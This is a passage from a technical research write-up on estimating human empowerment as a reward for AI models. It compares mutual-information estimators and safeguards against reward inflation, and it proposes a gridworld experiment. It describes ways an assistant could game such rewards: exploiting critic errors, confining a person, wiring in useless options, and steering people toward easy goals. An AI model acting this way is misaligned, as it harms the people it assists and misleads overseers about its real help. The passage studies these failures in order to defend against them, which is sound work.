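| Separate generative models of each variable | failed | failed | nearly perfect |

On the additivity test, the critic-based methods gave a ratio close to 1 instead of 2 once many rows were visible. The log N ceiling is part of the reason. With a batch of 256, InfoNCE gives 7.76 bits for a panel of ten switches and 8.00 bits for two such panels scored together, a ratio of 1.03. Song and Ermon conclude that optimising these estimators is not necessarily related to optimising mutual information.

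Later work has narrowed the problem. *MINDE* (2023), which estimates information with diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise from data), reports that its method did well on all three tests with the digits and that no other neural estimator passed them all. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that methods of this kind fail or become unreliable when there are fewer samples than dimensions in the data. They also need far more computation, which matters for a reward that training must keep updating. *MIST* (2025) applies the digit tests to an estimator trained with supervised learning.

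The processing test can expose inflation directly. In the first panel example, the half-trained decoder's estimate rose from 1.5 bits to 2.0 when the assistant disconnected four buttons. Disconnecting them merges four lamps into one outcome, darkness. Merging outcomes is a form of processing, so the estimate should not have risen.

However, an estimator can pass for one behaviour and fail for another. In the dead room with the sign, ESR correctly gives zero when a tester presses buttons at random, but gives 3 bits for the person who habitually presses the number on the sign. The tests therefore need to use the behaviour that the assistant's training produces. Song and Ermon also point out that passing is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. An estimate that is always twice the true value would pass, although it would do little harm as a reward because it ranks policies correctly.

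### An upper bound beside the lower one

A lower bound cannot show that a reward is too high, but an upper bound can. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose one for situations where the probability of each outcome after each action, p(s′ | a), is known:

upper bound = average of log p(s′ | a) over real pairs − the same average over shuffled pairs

For the panel that misfires one time in ten, the first average is −0.75 bits and the second is −5.38, so the bound is 4.63 bits. The true value is 2.25 bits, and the logarithm of the number of buttons already limits it to 3. On a panel that never misfires, most shuffled pairs are impossible, so the logarithm of their probability is minus infinity and the bound is infinite. The bound equals the true information only when the true information is zero, so it is most useful when the person has little influence. If half of all presses misfire,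 the bound is 1.05 bits and the true value is 0.60.

A different upper bound, which Cheng and colleagues credit to earlier work, compares the probability of each outcome after the person's action with its average probability after the other actions in the batch. With 256 presses on the panel that misfires one time in ten, this bound averages 2.27 bits. InfoNCE with the same known probabilities averages 2.23, so the true value lies between the two. Cheng and colleagues found the upper bound numerically unstable. It is infinite whenever no other action in the batch could have produced the outcome, which would happen constantly on a panel with 20 switches.

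Both bounds require the outcome probabilities, which a designer has only in a simulator. Cheng and colleagues also train a network q to supply them, and the result is then

learned reading = true information + KL(shuffled pairs ‖ q) − KL(real pairs ‖ q)

The last term is the network's error on real data. If that error is at most ε, the learned estimate may be above the true value, but it can't be more than ε below it. An ESR reward that exceeds the learned estimate by more than ε must therefore be too high, although ε is hard to measure.

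In the dead room, a network that cannot read the sign predicts the lamp perfectly from her press, so its error on real data is zero. The learned bound is still valid, but it is far too high to show that the reward is spurious. If the bound is instead computed from the room's actual wiring, the outcome probabilities do not depend on her press, so the bound is zero and the 3 bits of reward are clearly spurious. Paired bounds therefore work best where the designer already has a good model of the environment.

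### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often guard against overestimates by training several networks and using the lowest value. To do the same for empowerment, the designer would train several critics and reward the assistant with the smallest estimate.

In the earlier example, 1,000 equally good states had independent errors of 0.5 nats, and the state with the highest estimate was overrated by 1.6 nats on average. Taking the minimum of four independent critics reduces this to about 0.5 nats. But the minimum also makes a typical state look 0.5 nats worse than it is, so the most overrated state still has an advantage of about 1.0 nats over a typical one. Averaging the four critics would reduce that advantage to 0.8 nats. Inflation depends on differences between policies, so averaging works better here.

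Taking the minimum is more useful when critics disagree mainly about unfamiliar situations. If their errors are 0.1 nats in familiar rooms and 1 nat in unfamiliar ones, the minimum lowers the estimates by about those amounts. This discourages the assistant from leading a person into places where the critics' estimates are unreliable, but also from giving her new options. Strouse and colleagues did the reverse, rewarding disagreement to encourage exploration.

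Taking the minimum does not remove errors that the critics share. For example, if none of the four critics has access to the screen, all four will give the same wrong answer. No published study seems to have tested this safeguard on a human-empowerment reward, so the argument for it relies on its use elsewhere and on calculations like these.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The designer can also penalise the assistant for departing from a policy that people already trust, such as one that imitates a human helper. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it is under the trusted policy.

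The guarantee follows from splitting the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it under the trusted policy. The new policy can exploit the leftover only by visiting different states and actions. Measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy,

true improvement ≥ r × proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where r is the correlation and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the trusted policy's. The χ² divergence is the average squared difference between the two sets of visit frequencies, relative to the trusted ones. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.2. If χ² is 4, the floor is −0.4, so the person could end up worse off.

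Comparing how often two assistants visit each state works better than comparing their actions when one rare action has lasting effects. Suppose the trusted assistant has a 0.1% chance of cutting a wire at each step and the new one has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.014 nats per step. But after 100 steps, the new assistant has cut the wire in 63% of episodes and the trusted one in 10%, so the χ² divergence between their distributions over the wire's state is 3.4.

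Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on a small gridworld, traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human preferences. Penalising differences in visits gave higher true reward than penalising differences in actions in every environment. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version. These results are good evidence for the safeguard in general, but none of the tasks involved empowerment.

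Their theory, like Marklund and colleagues' theorems, does not cover mutual information as the true reward, because it assumes a fixed reward for each state and action. It does cover a reward for whether the person gets what she wants. A designer could therefore use the person's success as the true reward and a frozen estimator as the proxy, which would cover inflation and objective gaps together. But the designer would have to measure how well the estimate correlates with the person's success under the trusted policy.

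The trusted policy must also give some probability to every useful action. If it never moves a block, χ² is infinite for any assistant that does. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to tell the two policies apart and use it to estimate how much their visits differ. That network is also a learned density ratio, so the assistant's policy might exploit its errors too.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the common KL penalty on actions can also fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x³ under the trusted policy, so that an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. A new policy that produces such an error one time in a thousand gains at least 10 units of reward on average,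 and its KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, outcomes that rare would have errors of about 28, and the gain would be only 0.03. The new policy has a χ² divergence of about a million, so a χ² penalty would rule it out.

Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, but they warn that future rewards may differ. An assistant's InfoNCE estimate never exceeds log N, so its overestimates cannot have a heavy tail. The raw scores in ESR have no such limit, and how their errors are distributed is an open question.

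### Replacing the critic with a formula

If an estimate is computed from a model of the environment, the policy has no critic to mislead. The linear-Gaussian method computes empowerment this way for continuous systems. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses it for an "altruistic" agent, which chooses the action that leads to the state where another agent's empowerment is highest. The method always assumes linear effects and Gaussian noise, and this agent also assumes that everyone else takes no action while it chooses.

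The designer chooses the noise level. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) points out that capacity is infinite in a deterministic continuous system, because arbitrarily small differences can carry information. Some noise is needed to make it finite, and the amount can change which state looks better. Suppose that in one room a person can push an object strongly in one direction (gain 10), and in another she can push it weakly in two directions (gain 2 each), with a total action variance of 1. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the first room scores 3.3 bits and the second scores 1.6. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the first scores 10.0 bits and the second scores higher, at 14.3.

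An assistant can also exploit the linear approximation. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard version is accurate only for small actions, because it measures how outcomes change when the person departs slightly from doing nothing. If a person has a wall one centimetre away on every side, a tiny push still moves her freely, so the formula could give her the same score as if there were no walls. An assistant could therefore confine her and lose little reward.

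Chung and colleagues also tested the standard method on a simulated one-legged hopper that had fallen over. The empowerment values were very noisy and dropped to a low level, and the hopper did not recover. Their own version measures effects around the actions the controller plans to take. With it, the hopper got up and stayed balanced in a crouch. The experiment used a known model of the robot's body to estimate the robot's own empowerment. Doing the same for a human would require an equally good model of how her actions affect the world, and water-filling would then give her potential empowerment, not the information in her actual behaviour.

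### Measuring what the person attains

None of these methods detects information that is accurate but useless to the person. For that, someone has to measure whether she gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a "satisfaction floor" that needs only two statistics from records of use. P is the share of sessions in which the person attains the goal she was pursuing. K is the average number of goals on a list that a session satisfies, intended or not. If the list has N equally likely goals, c = K ÷ N is the chance of satisfying a goal by accident, and

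goal revelation ≥ P log2 (P ÷ c) + (1 − P) log2 [(1 − P) ÷ (1 − c)]

The right-hand side is the floor. For the eight-button panel, suppose the person wants a particular lamp, each equally often, and presses its button.

| Panel | P | K | Information from her presses (bits) | Satisfaction floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight live | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One press in ten misfires | 0.9 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
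| Four dead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Four dead, then wired to flickers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.05 |
| Lamps shifted by one place | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.19 |

The flickers raise the information by a bit and leave the floor unchanged. A designer needs to look at P as well as the floor. In the last row, the floor is above zero although she never gets her lamp, because failing every time also differs from chance. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, whether P is above or below c shows the direction of the difference.

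The floor is the Barber–Agakov bound for a simple decoder whose only input is which goals the session satisfied. The decoder has a single adjustable weight, so there is no large network to overfit. With 1,000 sessions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of P is 1.6 percentage points. Finding out which goal she was pursuing in each session is harder. The result also depends on the list of goals and on where one session ends and the next begins.

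Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training on the floor. For example, if the goal labels come from asking people, an assistant rewarded for the floor could encourage them to name goals that are easy for it to satisfy, and P would rise even though nobody had gained any ability.

Heitzig and Potham do use attainment as an objective. They measure a person's power as log2 Σ Cᶻ, where C is her chance of attaining each goal and z is an exponent. They derive this formula from requirements such as that unreachable goals add nothing and that power in two unrelated situations adds up. Her power is at least as high as her capacity if the goals are the possible outcomes, z is 1, and she is fully rational. On the panel that misfires one time in ten, her power is log2 (8 × 0.9), or 2.85 bits, compared with a capacity of 2.25. Her power can fall below her capacity if she makes mistakes, because capacity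 doesn't take them into account.

In exchange, the designer must specify things that empowerment left out, including a set of possible goals that together cover every state. The measured power depends heavily on how finely these goals divide the states. Suppose there is one goal for each of the eight lamps and a single catch-all goal for all displays without a lit lamp. On the half-dead panel, she can attain four lamps and the catch-all, so her power is log2 5, or 2.32 bits, with no discount for delay. Wiring the dead buttons to flickers doesn't change this. But if each flicker counts as a separate goal, the wiring raises her power to log2 9, or 3.17 bits, and the assistant again gains from useless options. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals from how large language models represent human goals in general, which would avoid using data about the individual.

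The designer also needs a model of how a person would act for each goal she might have. If the model assumes she would relearn shifted wiring instantly, the assistant could shift it without penalty. Decoder rewards also depend on a human model, but here the model has to cover goals she may never have pursued. Heitzig and Potham leave testing to a companion paper, so the evidence for their objective so far consists of mathematics and worked examples.

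### An experiment that could settle the question

The measurement missing from the literature could be made in a small world. The obstacle gridworld, with a person and two movable blocks on 25 squares, has 6,900 states. Adding a screen that is either off or shows one of four directions raises that to 34,500, still few enough to calculate exactly how the person's actions affect later states. The simulated person would have a known goal in each episode and a known habit of sometimes following the screen, so the experimenter could calculate her information and success exactly.

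The world should also contain opportunities for the faults described earlier:

- The assistant can switch the screen on, and can turn its camera away from it.
- It can start a random process that moves a block.
- It can permanently lock a block in place.
- It can connect some of her actions to lights that have nothing to do with her goal.

The experimenter would train one assistant on the exact information and a separate assistant on each estimator: a decoder with a model of the person, InfoNCE, MINE, ESR with and without anchored scores, and a measure of spread. After every round, the experimenter would record the reward estimate, the exact information, the capacity and the rate at which the person reaches her goal, and plot all four on one graph. For ESR, the experimenter would have to calculate the exact information both with and without the assistant's action as an input, because ESR's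 networks use that input but its stated objective does not.

| Estimate | Exact information | Goal success | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | rises | the reward works in this world |
| rises | flat or falls | any | inflation |
| rises | rises | flat or falls | objective gap |
| flat | rises | rises | saturation or another underestimate |

The evidence for inflation would be strong if the estimate rose while the exact information fell in most of about 20 training runs, and this did not happen with the assistant trained on the exact information. If the assistant trained on the exact information also left the person worse at reaching her goals, the objective would be at fault as well. If the capacity fell while the exact information rose, that would mean the assistant was removing options she seldom used.

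If the trained assistants did not inflate their estimates, that might only be because they learned badly. In a world this small, the experimenter can check by freezing the estimator after each round and calculating the policy that maximises it, without using reinforcement learning. If even that policy never raised the estimate while lowering the exact information, the estimator would be safe in this world at that point in training. If the calculated policy did this and the trained assistants did not, the estimate could be inflated but the assistants had not learned how. Repeating the calculation after each refit would also show whether retraining removes such policies or only replaces them with others.
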